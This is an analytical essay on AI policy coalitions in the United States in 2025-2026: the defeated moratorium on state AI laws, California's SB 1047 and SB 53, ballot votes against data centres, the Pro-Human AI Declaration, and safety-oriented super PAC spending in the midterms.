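Other factors besides the word helped make these controls possible. Biden's 2023 order had promised "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, and it used a Cold War law on defence production to make developers report their safety tests. A government could therefore use security powers while talking about safety. Models had also become much better at hacking, which would have given any president reason to respond. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that some of the tasks in Trump's order resemble those in Biden's. It also quotes a presidential memorandum, signed three days after Trump's order, that uses language similar to that of alignment researchers in requiring AI systems used for national security to be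 "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

"Security" is already acquiring several meanings, as "safety" did. In 2023 the British government defined "AI security" as protecting AI systems from attackers. Two years later, it used "security" mainly to mean protecting the country from people who misuse AI. Germany, which is planning its own institute, has less use for the distinction between "safety" and "security" because *Sicherheit* means both. But according to LawAI, a legal research group, the plan gives the "security" side to the cybersecurity agency and the "safety" side to the agency that regulates telecoms and energy. Germans are still arguing about how much the institute should cover.

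## Alliances without a common name: state AI laws and data centres

On 1 July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of its ban on enforcing state AI laws. Unions, songwriters, child-safety campaigners, Republican governors, civil rights lawyers and groups worried about catastrophic AI had all opposed the ban, but they never named their alliance. In November 2026, voters in about 40 American towns restricted data centres, which house the computers that run AI, also without a common name. A coalition evidently doesn't need an umbrella label to win, at least when its members only have to agree on what they oppose.

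### Who opposed the moratorium

Congress has never passed a general law on AI, so the states have written their own. On 22 May 2025, the House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing nearly all of these laws for ten years. Supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. The clause was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

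The opponents were defending very different things:

- Musicians, actors and writers wanted to keep control of their work. The Human Artistry Campaign's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) defended state laws that make companies disclose their training material, because artists can hardly prove a theft without them. For songwriters, wrote McAnally (2025), who runs their North American association, state laws were often the only quick way to fight voice cloning.
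- More than 30 labour organisations, including those of nurses, lift builders and American football players, signed a letter from the AFL-CIO (2025), the main American union federation. They wanted states to be able to protect jobs, nurses' clinical judgement, and warehouse workers whose employers monitor them even in the bathroom.
- Forty state attorneys general, 260 state lawmakers and 17 Republican governors defended their power to legislate, as the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* records. It also quotes civil rights groups, who feared that patients would have no redress when an automated system denied them care, and the conservative Heritage Foundation, which wanted states to curb "Big Tech's worst abuses".
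- Child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media defended state protections against harmful chatbots and social media. A road-safety group wanted to keep state rules on self-driving cars.

Safety organisations mostly used arguments from other groups. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that laws protecting children and artists were at risk, and Encode (formerly Encode Justice) helped lead the child-safety letters. Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter of 25 June from more than 100 organisations, dealt mainly with discrimination, deepfakes and harm to children, and mentioned cyberattacks and biological weapons once, at the end of a long sentence.

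That letter brought together groups from both sides of the 2023 quarrel. Its signatories included Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation. Five days later, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, signed another letter against the ban alongside Data & Society, which had backed the pause letter's critics. The signatories of the 25 June letter admitted they would disagree about other parts of the bill but wrote that "when it comes to this provision, we are united".

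Unions, artists, the Heritage Foundation and Republican senators all blamed the same opponent, "Big Tech". The conservative activist Mike Davis and the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, both called the ban on state AI laws "AI amnesty". A name for the alliance might have made it smaller, since "AI justice" would probably have put off the Heritage Foundation, and "AI safety" might have put off people who associated the term with those companies.

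In June 2025, Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* described protests against AI as scattered and lacking a leader or a shared story. The description was fair, but within weeks a threat to all the protesting groups had brought them together, though they still had no leader or shared story.

### How the vote turned

Senate rules let a budget bill pass by a simple majority, but only if its provisions concern the budget. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the commerce committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal grants. This backfired, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). Opponents warned that states with AI laws could lose their share of $42 billion for broadband, as well as of the $500 million in new money that Cruz had attached.

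On 29 June, Cruz made a deal with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the ban's loudest Republican critic. It cut the ban to five years and exempted laws on child safety and artists' likenesses, as long as they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. That night, the research group LawAI published an analysis suggesting that the exemption might not work, because a law written to deal with AI burdens it by design. Even Tennessee's law against copying artists' voices might not have qualified.

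The next day, advocacy groups sent this analysis to Senate leaders, while Davis and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon urged Bannon's audience to call their senators. Davis also texted Trump and advised him to stay neutral, as AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) reported. Blackburn withdrew from the deal that evening and joined Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to remove the whole clause. In a statement quoted in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025), she warned that Big Tech could go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives", naming three constituencies without giving them a common label.

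Several people have claimed or received credit for the result. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* suggests that Blackburn might not have changed her mind without Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and LawAI. In *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* (Nguyen), Republican staff and lobbyists, along with a Future of Life Institute official, credit Bannon and Davis. Blackburn's office disputed that Bannon had persuaded her. The legal analysis gave her a reason to leave the deal and the phone calls gave her political cover, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

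The margin of 99 to 1 makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Democrats and their allies held 47 seats, so they needed only four Republicans, and Nguyen reports that they got the fourth when Susan Collins backed Blackburn's amendment. Most other Republicans had been ready to accept the ban until it was clear that it would fail. Even Cruz voted to remove it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

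Transformer calls the vote a victory for opponents of technology companies more than for AI safety. It argues that a ban limited to rules on extreme risks would probably have passed. Blackburn's behaviour supports this view, since she accepted the ban when she thought it spared laws protecting children and artists, and turned against it only when she learned that it might not. But she was only one senator, and the unions and state officials might have fought the narrower ban too.

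### Federal preemption after the vote

Republicans tried again that November to preempt state AI laws (override them with a federal law), this time with Trump's open support. Thirty-six attorneys general from both parties objected, according to NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025), and Congress left the measure out of its annual defence bill.

On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and restricted broadband money for states whose laws conflicted with federal policy, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order also called for a proposal for a federal law. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, wrote that it had "neutered" the states' ability to regulate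 AI. This overstates the order's effect, because a president can sue states and withhold some funds but can't repeal their laws, and the administration still needed Congress to override them.

In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It offered twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in exchange for suspending state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

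| Proposal | Duration | State laws it would spare |
|---|---|---|
| House bill, May 2025 | Ten years | Very few |
| Blackburn–Cruz deal, June 2025 | Five years | Those on child safety and artists' likenesses, if not too burdensome |
| Law requested by the December 2025 order | Not stated | Those on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and states' own use of AI |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Three years | Those that do not regulate AI development |

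The exemptions after May 2025 closely match members of the alliance. A child-safety group or a town fighting a data centre had less to fear from the law Trump requested than from the original ban. The 2026 draft could have divided the alliance further, because it offered safety groups the outside audits many of them wanted.

The alliance largely held, although its members objected to the draft for different reasons. One safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Demand Progress' *AI Preemption* (2026) warned that companies would claim almost any state law regulated "development", including laws on civil rights, child safety and fraud. A Massachusetts Democrat and an Ohio Republican organised a letter against the draft from 203 state legislators in 42 states.

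By late November 2026, Congress had still not preempted the states' laws. The privacy group EPIC, which had contested every attempt at preemption since the order, was arguing that no president or agency could erase those laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

### Two California bills

In California, some of the same groups tried to pass a law on advanced AI instead of stopping one. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote two bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later.

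| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act |
| Safety plan | Compulsory, with a yearly outside audit | Compulsory and public, with no outside audit |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Release of a model | Forbidden if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed, with a published report |
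| Main penalty | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, for a first violation that did harm | Up to $1 million per violation |

Encode and an economic-justice group sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53, each time with an organisation focused on AI safety. SB 1047 had the more famous supporters, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, and the actors' union and the National Organization for Women also supported it. But OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress opposed it, and Anthropic gave it only guarded support after winning changes. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Meta and OpenAI spoke well of it after Newsom signed it.

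The new title may have helped a little. "Transparency" was the most common principle in the AI guidelines that Jobin and colleagues collected, and few companies want to oppose it in public. But newspapers called both proposals AI safety bills, and SB 53 also uses "catastrophic risk", which is at least as alarming as SB 1047's "critical harm". If alarming language had defeated SB 1047, it should have hurt SB 53 too.

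The contents of SB 53 and SB 1047 explain their different outcomes better than their vocabulary does. A company could meet most of SB 53's requirements by publishing a safety plan, following it and reporting serious incidents, and the largest developers had already promised to do much of this. SB 1047 could have stopped a release and made a developer pay heavily after a disaster. Wiener also removed an outside-audit requirement from SB 53 shortly before Anthropic endorsed it, while the bill's vocabulary stayed much the same.

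Newsom's explanation of his veto also concerned the bill's contents. He objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of their use, and might give the public a false sense of security. But he later signed SB 53, which also singles out the largest developers, so its weaker duties probably mattered more to him than which models it covered.

Newsom's circumstances had also changed. After the veto he asked a group of experts for advice, and one of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. In June 2025 the group recommended more transparency, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, which gave him a respectable basis for signing a bill like SB 53. The Senate had also just left states free to regulate AI. Two bills are too few to separate these influences completely, but the name looks like the least important.

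### Local opposition to data centres

AI companies need enormous amounts of electricity, land and cooling water for their data centres, and people who live near a proposed site can often vote on it. According to Jacobin's *Critics of AI Aren't Anti-Tech Extremists*, companies had built or won approval for 1,416 data centres in 45 American states in 2025.

Opponents of data centres give many reasons, most of which have little to do with what AI does. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, local control and land use. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026), Mahoney describes anger over bills and pollution, and notes that Black environmental organisers had been fighting such projects for years. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026),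 an organiser in El Paso says rural Texans resented leaders who closed schools for lack of money while giving data centres billions. Texas's tax exemption for data centres may cost about $3.3 billion.

These reasons appeal to people on both the left and the right. In March 2026, Sanders and Schneier noted that progressives and Trump voters were resisting projects together in states such as Maryland, Arizona and Michigan, but only locally so far. In Ohio, a bipartisan group called Conserve Ohio helped ten cities and villages add restrictions on large data centres to their charters. All ten measures passed in November, some with more than 70% of the vote.

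Data centres won only one of 41 local votes in the US, in Harwood, North Dakota (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites a count of ten states, while Ruddock counts 13, presumably by including other kinds of measure. The results show that the industry had trouble winning even when opponents had to persuade a whole town. But 98% of American towns wouldn't necessarily vote the same way, because such votes are most likely where opponents are already organised.

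The campaigners did not need an umbrella label because they had a building to oppose. Villagers know what a data centre is and where the company wants to put it. A dispute over one site also concerns daily life and has somebody specific to blame, and both were true of the messages shared most often by the protesters Ketelaars studied. The Sierra Club's campaign to save Echo Park in the 1950s had the same advantage.

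If campaigners don't name their coalition, others may do it for them. Jacobin reports that American intelligence documents warn of "anti-tech violent extremist activity" against data centres, and argues that the phrase reduces worries about water, jobs and corporate power to a single ideology. Jacobin is a socialist magazine that sympathises with the protesters, but its argument holds here, because a farmer can object to one data centre without opposing technology in general.

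The alliance could also become partisan, as environmentalism did. The next governors of Georgia and Maine, both Democrats, have called for a pause in building data centres, and Trump has accused the "Radical Left" of trying to lose them to China. Some Republicans still want limits. According to The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, religious and populist sceptics favour restricting construction, while most elected Republicans prefer to make the companies pay extra for power or generate their own.

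### Agreeing on a law

Blocking a proposal is easier than passing a law, because everyone who votes no gets the same result whatever their reason. The 2025 alliance did not have to decide whether an artist's copyright mattered more than a nurse's working conditions, but writing a new law would force such choices. IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* reports that Blackburn complained in the Senate that Congress had failed to pass its own bills on privacy and on copying artists' likenesses. Those bills remained unpassed after the 99 votes. Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) suggested that the fight might have made it harder to resume work on a federal law on children's online safety.

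The data-centre campaigns did produce law, since a town charter is binding, but their measures mostly forbid or restrict construction. A broader agreement would probably divide the campaigners. For example, if a company built its own gas-fired power station, residents worried about their electricity bills might be satisfied, but those worried about pollution would be angrier. A pause on construction postpones this disagreement, which helps explain why candidates like it.

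Low (2026), in *How are environmental non-governmental organizations setting the agenda on artificial intelligence governance?*, examined eight reports and interviewed nine people about environmental groups' work on AI. The groups used "justice" to connect digital rights with energy and climate, and interviewees wanted workable compromises rather than full agreement. More than 130 organisations signed a joint statement with 15 demands for the Paris AI summit. A loose alliance can therefore agree on a list of demands, but agreeing on one doesn't require any member to give something up.

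An alliance that can only oppose legislation may still influence the agenda. After the 2025 vote, supporters of preemption had to offer exemptions, a shorter ban and eventually audits of the leading companies. The alliance did not write these offers, but fear of another defeat probably encouraged them. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard. If its drafters offer strong rules on advanced AI in exchange for weaker state laws on hiring or copyright, safety groups will have to decide whether to accept a deal that their 2025 allies would probably oppose.

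## "Pro-human" and "pro-safety" in American politics, 2025 and 2026

The alliance that defeated the ban on state AI laws in 2025 had no name or leader. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, soon tried to provide both for a similar coalition by inviting unions, churches, parents and right-wing broadcasters to call themselves "pro-human". During the November 2026 midterm elections, journalists used "pro-safety" for groups whose election spending favoured stricter AI rules, though their donors disagreed about what was wrong with AI.

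### A ban on superintelligence

In October 2025 the institute published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Signatories included Prince Harry, his wife Meghan, Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon, President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and five Nobel laureates.

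The statement was much tougher than the institute's earlier ones. In 2015 the signatories had asked for research, and in 2023 for a six-month pause. It also reached well beyond scientists. But it made only one demand, about a technology that did not yet exist, and offered little to a parent worried about chatbots or an actor worried about work. Trippenbach and colleagues tested their messages in the same month and found that those about jobs and children moved Americans more than those about extinction.

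### The meeting in New Orleans

About 90 people met in a Marriott hotel in New Orleans from 26 to 28 January 2026. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reported that guests did not know who else was coming until they entered the room. Church leaders and conservative academics joined union representatives and the progressives who had drafted Bernie Sanders to run for president. Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, had invited people personally and had tried out the idea at a smaller meeting in Manhattan.

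The institute invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, one of the institute's directors, said this was deliberate, because she had seen companies' interests take over other meetings through their size and money. By contrast, the institute's 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, included more than 100 leading figures in technology. The heads of several AI companies endorsed the 23 principles that came out of it, but by 2026 the institute's leaders regarded some of the people involved as the problem.

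In *Keep the Future Human*, a participant's account, Richardson writes that Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, opened the meeting by warning of a "race to replace" people and asked for a declaration by the end of it. The NBC News article *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech* says that organisations including the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America drafted the text, while the institute brought them together and ran the process. The institute wrote the preamble itself. Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, missed the meeting but helped draft the text.

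Nguyen reports that 94% of those present approved even the least popular principle. The figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the institute had chosen the guests, earlier workshops had already worked on the text, and any principle that people strongly disliked would presumably have been dropped. Still, the guests included allies of both Bannon and Sanders, and they could easily have agreed on nothing.

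### Thirty-three principles

The institute released the Pro-Human AI Declaration on 4 March. The organisers count 33 principles, although the news agency AFP counted 34, and they sort them by theme into five groups:

- human control of AI
- limits on the power of a few companies
- protection for children, families and communities
- personal freedom and privacy
- legal responsibility for AI companies

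This is a clear case of frame extension, in which a movement takes in the concerns of people it wants to recruit. The institute began with the fear of losing control of advanced AI, and that fear still dominates the opening theme, which includes the ban on superintelligence and a compulsory off-switch. The other four themes deal mostly with monopolies, childhood, faith, privacy and legal liability. The safety movement had already been moving in this direction. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, argues that since 2023 it has come to worry about lost jobs and corporate power as well as extinction. (Justen works for a journalism centre that a major funder of AI safety supports.)

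The word "replace" connects the preamble's themes. In the preamble, AI replaces people "as creators, counselors, caregivers and companions", then in most jobs, and an "influential fringe" wants to replace humanity altogether. A screenwriter, a pastor and a researcher who fears extinction can each find their own worry in that sequence. Gerhards and Rucht thought a broad frame would work only if people found the connection between its problems plausible, and this connection is easier to follow than most.

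Frame extension often upsets a movement's existing members, but there is little sign of that here. Pause AI, ControlAI and the head of MIRI all signed, probably because the organisers had added demands but kept the one that mattered most to these groups. For the AFT, this was closer to frame bridging. Weingarten said the union and the institute had been "on parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it", since the AFT already had its own rules for AI in schools.

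Some principles clearly suit particular constituencies. The pairings below are judgements, because signatories did not have to say which principles they cared about.

| Principle | What it asks for | Who has most reason to want it | Definite enough to enforce? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Superintelligence Race | A ban until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it | Groups worried about extinction | Partly, since nobody has the job of judging agreement |
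| Pre-Deployment Safety Testing | Tests of whether chatbots increase suicidal thoughts and other known harms | Parents and teachers | Yes |
| Defense of Family and Community Bonds | AI that does not supplant family, friendship or faith communities | Churches and social conservatives | No |
| No AI Personhood | No legal personhood for AI systems | Religious groups | Yes |
| Shared Prosperity | Broad sharing of AI's economic benefits | Unions and progressives | No |
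| Liberty | AI that does not curtail speech, religion or association | Conservatives and civil-liberties groups | No |
| Data Rights and Privacy | A right to see, correct and delete personal data, even in training sets | Privacy groups | Yes |
| Personal Liability | Criminal penalties for executives in the worst cases | Bereaved parents and consumer advocates | Yes |

About a dozen of the 33 principles are specific enough for a legislator to turn into a bill, including those on labelling AI-generated content, shutting systems down and suing developers for defects. Parents fared well because the principles on children and chatbots are among the most precise. Unions fared worse because "Democratic Authority Over Major Transitions" calls for democratic support for decisions about AI's role in work but doesn't specify who would vote, or on what.

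Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's January *Pro-Human AI Declaration* had to agree only with "the spirit" of its principles, and none of the principles binds them. A signatory could therefore back the whole list and later oppose a bill based on any part of it.

### What the declaration leaves out

No principle mentions discrimination, bias or race. One is that AI should be "transparent, accountable, reliable", which covers two of the three ideas in the FAccT conference's name but omits fairness. The text does not address face recognition, predictive policing or programs that sort job applicants. The principles on liability and on finding out why a system failed might help a man whom police arrested because of a faulty face recognition match. But companies would not have to report error rates for different groups, the kind of figures Buolamwini and Gebru published in 2018.

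The subject did come up in New Orleans. Richardson describes a discussion of communities affected by algorithms in employment and lending, and the guest list included the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and a group called Black in AI Safety and Ethics. None of the participants quoted in the press explained the omission. The most likely reason is that many conservatives now associate the subject with diversity programmes, so fewer of them would have signed if it had been named.

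The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, an arm of the union federation, signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) but published its own supplement, which appears below the principles. The institute warned of "discriminatory and anti-worker outcomes" and asked for stronger bargaining rights and protection of copyright and workers' civil rights. It also rejected the idea that the spread of AI was inevitable. Many of the declaration's conservative supporters would have had trouble accepting the passage on collective bargaining.

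The main text also omits copyright, although the actors' union SAG-AFTRA signed it. It does not mention data centres or their electricity use either. Joe Allen, who used to cover technology for Bannon's programme, told Nguyen that the guests quickly agreed AI alone should not run lethal weapons, but the only weapons the principles mention are weapons of mass destruction.

### Who signed and who did not

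More than 40 organisations backed the declaration at its release. According to its website, 313 organisations and 908 individuals had backed it by December 2026. These totals somewhat overstate the coalition's strength, because a list from the spring includes the business sportphotoevents.com and several duplicate names. But the list also includes the AFT, SAG-AFTRA, Common Cause, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, all of which have members or political influence. The North Carolina Environmental Justice Network, from the state where the Warren County protests took place, also signed.

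Some signatures crossed the old divide between AI safety and AI ethics. Meredith Whittaker, who had called warnings of extinction a "ghost story" in 2023, signed a text that would prohibit superintelligence. So did the education fund of Demand Progress, whose adviser had told the other guests in New Orleans that everyone worried about AI was on the same side and that the tension between ethics and safety hurt both.

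The best-known research groups in AI ethics were missing from the spring list, among them the Distributed AI Research Institute, Data & Society, the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute. Some already had other allies. In July 2025 the AI Now Institute helped organise a "People's AI Action Plan" with more than 90 organisations, including unions, environmental justice groups and consumer groups. Ten foundations had also started Humanity AI, a $500 million programme announced in October 2025, which the MacArthur Foundation says will give people "a stake in the future" of AI. These efforts used similar language, but joining them did not require sharing a platform with Bannon.

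*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a Future of Life Institute website for the New Orleans meeting, lists guests from the ACLU, the Heritage Foundation, the privacy group EPIC and the Center for AI Safety. None of the four was among the signing organisations that spring, and none seems to have publicly explained why. Large organisations are often slow to sign other people's statements, so their absence may not mean they disagreed.

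Two other cases are better documented. The Future of Life Institute first listed the AFL-CIO as a signatory, then corrected this to the AFL-CIO's Tech Institute. Project Liberty Institute, which promotes people's control over their own data, signed but noted that the provisions on liability and competition "will need elaboration". Those provisions are among the declaration's most demanding for companies.

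### Eight to one

The declaration came with an online survey of 1,004 likely voters, which Tavern Research ran on 19 and 20 February. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports that 80% preferred humans in charge of AI with strong oversight, while 10% preferred fast development with light regulation. Among people who voted in 2024, 89% of Kamala Harris's voters and 73% of Trump's preferred the first option. The ban on superintelligence was supported by 69% and opposed by 9%, and 77% wanted criminal penalties for executives in the worst cases.

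The wording strongly favoured the organisers. The winning option mentioned protecting children, strong privacy rights and holding companies accountable. The losing option was about moving fast, avoiding heavy rules and letting markets decide, and it mentioned no benefits such as new medicines or better jobs. A voter might reasonably pick the more attractive description without supporting every policy behind it. The questions about single principles are more useful, but they also left out trade-offs, such as how much slower medical research people would accept in exchange for a ban.

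Respondents judged principles, and their answers are good evidence that Trump and Harris voters have similar worries about AI, which other surveys had also found. The survey doesn't show that "pro-human" is the best name for those worries, because no group saw the same principles under "AI safety" or "responsible AI".

### Several campaigns under one name

The Future of Life Institute paid for much of the publicity. In February 2026 it started an advertising campaign called Protect What's Human, with a budget of up to $8 million, according to *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). The advertisements ran in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, all of which would elect a senator that November. As a charity, the institute could not endorse candidates.

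Other groups adapted the message to their own supporters. Ekō, an online campaigning organisation, turned the declaration into a mass petition. In *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), Ekō blames "billionaires like Elon Musk and Sam Altman" and says AI is making "the rich even more filthy rich". The billionaire Richard Branson had signed the original declaration. Ekō also ran the petition as "Stop the Race to Replace Humans".

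On the right, the group Humans First tried to stay nonpartisan but failed within weeks. In March 2026 it held a public meeting in a New York church. Joe Allen represented the Trump movement, and one of the organisers, Jeremy Ornstein, had become known through the left-wing Sunrise Movement. During the meeting, David Sacks, then one of Trump's leading AI advisers, called the group "a censorship power play", according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. A month later Humans First became an organisation of "grassroots conservatives" supporting an "America First AI policy", the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reported.

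Humans First may have gained influence by choosing a side. In May it organised a letter in which more than 60 Trump supporters, including Bannon, urged the president to test and approve powerful models before their release (Fortune, 2026). Trump would probably have paid less attention to the same request from Ornstein. But the group, which had started by bringing together people from both parties, could no longer do so under its own name.

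Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) announced a separate Pro-Human AI Coalition on 15 September. Its five founders include Aguirre and the businessman Frank McCourt, who founded Project Liberty. The coalition's steering committee includes the Future of Life Institute, the Omidyar Network and the Canadian research institute Mila. Its more than 50 members come from technology, investment, philanthropy and policy research, and include the Atlantic Council and an Oxford research group.

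The Pro-Human AI Coalition wants to coordinate policy, work with countries other than the United States and China, create demand for better AI products and design a "pro-human AI stack", a set of technologies that others can build on. These plans are quite different from a list of prohibitions, and a foundation or an investor can help with them without joining a campaign against superintelligence. Because the coalition and the campaign share a name, it is hard for an outsider to tell which of them a "pro-human" organisation has joined.

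### Companies that are for humans too

AI companies could easily use similar words, since hardly anybody wants to be anti-human. In 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, was calling for "humanist" AI, with limits to keep it under human control (Shehadi, *British-Syrian AI boss Mustafa Suleyman calls for a 'humanist' AI*, 2025). In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models, which ranks human control above capability and finishing a task. Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than break the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). That month Altman also declared in a post that OpenAI was "unapologetically on Team Humanity" (quoted in International Viewpoint, *Battle over AI Creates New Political Allies and Enemies*, 2026).

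Microsoft's draft shares some of the declaration's substance as well as its vocabulary, since the two overlap on human control and shutdown. But Microsoft wrote the code itself and can change it, and it had not yet used the draft to train a model. A revised version is supposed to guide development from 2027. The declaration demands independent oversight with the power to prohibit a system, "not industry self-regulation."

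Suleyman has also signed the declaration, and its website lists him among its four most prominent supporters. In November 2025 he had announced a team at Microsoft to build what he called "humanist superintelligence". Perhaps he believes that the team's work will satisfy the conditions for lifting a ban. Even so, the organisers had kept companies out to stop them taking over the message, and within a year they were advertising the support of an executive whose company is developing the technology they want to prohibit. His signature makes the declaration look less extreme, but it also makes it easier for Microsoft to say that it is already pro-human.

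The unions were not consistently hostile to companies either. They routinely negotiate with employers, so they had no reason to treat every deal with a company as a betrayal. Weingarten praised an agreement between teachers' unions and Microsoft that protects students' data from use in training AI.

### Sanders and Bannon on one stage

The Future of Life Institute held its Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026, the day the separate coalition announced itself. The speakers included Sanders, Bannon, Weingarten, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco and Megan Garcia, whose son killed himself after talking to a chatbot. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic with a warning about superintelligence, also spoke (Curi, 2026, *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*).

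Sanders told the audience that regulating AI was "as American as apple pie". He and Bannon both attacked the power of the industry's richest men, but *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) describes the main differences in what they wanted from the government. Sanders and Greg Casar, who chairs the progressives in the House, were about to introduce a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. Sanders also wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with China to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology at once and deal with regulation at home afterwards.

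Bannon mostly wanted the president to act. Trump could tighten export controls without a vote in Congress, and in May Bannon had asked him to approve new models himself. Sanders needed Congress for his bill and Trump for his treaty. The disagreement over China would be hard to settle because a government is unlikely to secure an AI treaty with a country it is trying to shut out of the technology. Javaid and Huo (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI*, judged the two men's proposals "far apart".

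The declaration does not mention China, so people like these had been able to postpone that argument, much as the 2015 letter let LeCun and Yudkowsky postpone theirs. Garcia raised another possible dispute when she told Curi that parents would not accept "a bad AI law" in exchange for a good law on children's safety online. Such a deal could divide this coalition as easily as the alliance of 2025.

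The assembly got attention, and Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*). This is weak evidence that the name helped much, because Coxon's resignation was already in the news, AI agents had recently broken into companies' systems, and some heads of AI companies had endorsed a slower pace that weekend. An event with Sanders and Bannon on one stage would probably have drawn reporters that week under any name.

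### Two kinds of "pro-safety" money

The midterms on 3 November were the first general election in which AI groups spent heavily. They spent mostly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The news site Transformer tracked these committees and sorted them into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety". By 6 November the "pro-safety" ones had spent $44.4 million and the "pro-innovation" ones $27.9 million.

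Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, argues that these tags hide the people behind the money. The guide divides AI politics into six factions:

- The Tech Right wants fast development and one federal law in place of the states' laws.
- AI Safety wants binding rules for the leading developers, because advanced AI could be catastrophic.
- AI Populists think the problem is who controls AI, rather than the technology.
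- MAGA Populists are Trump supporters who distrust the technology companies, and many of them oppose data centres.
- AI Ethics has influence on policy but spent nothing on the elections.
- Pragmatists work on the text of bills and stay out of campaigns.

None of the six goes by "pro-human". The people at the assembly came from at least three of them.

The tag "pro-safety" covered both AI Safety and the AI Populists. The two had different donors and different plans for the parties, as a comparison with their main opponent shows:

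| | Public First network | Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Leading the Future network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faction | AI Safety | AI Populists | Tech Right |
| Main backers | Anthropic, its chief executive and some of its researchers | AI-industry employees, unions of teachers and professors, and Democratic donors | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman |
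| Political plan | Support friendly candidates in both parties | Defeat candidates close to the industry and make Democrats the party that opposes it | Support candidates in both parties who favour light regulation |
| Result | Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost | Every candidate it opposed lost | It lost all three competitive races it had picked |
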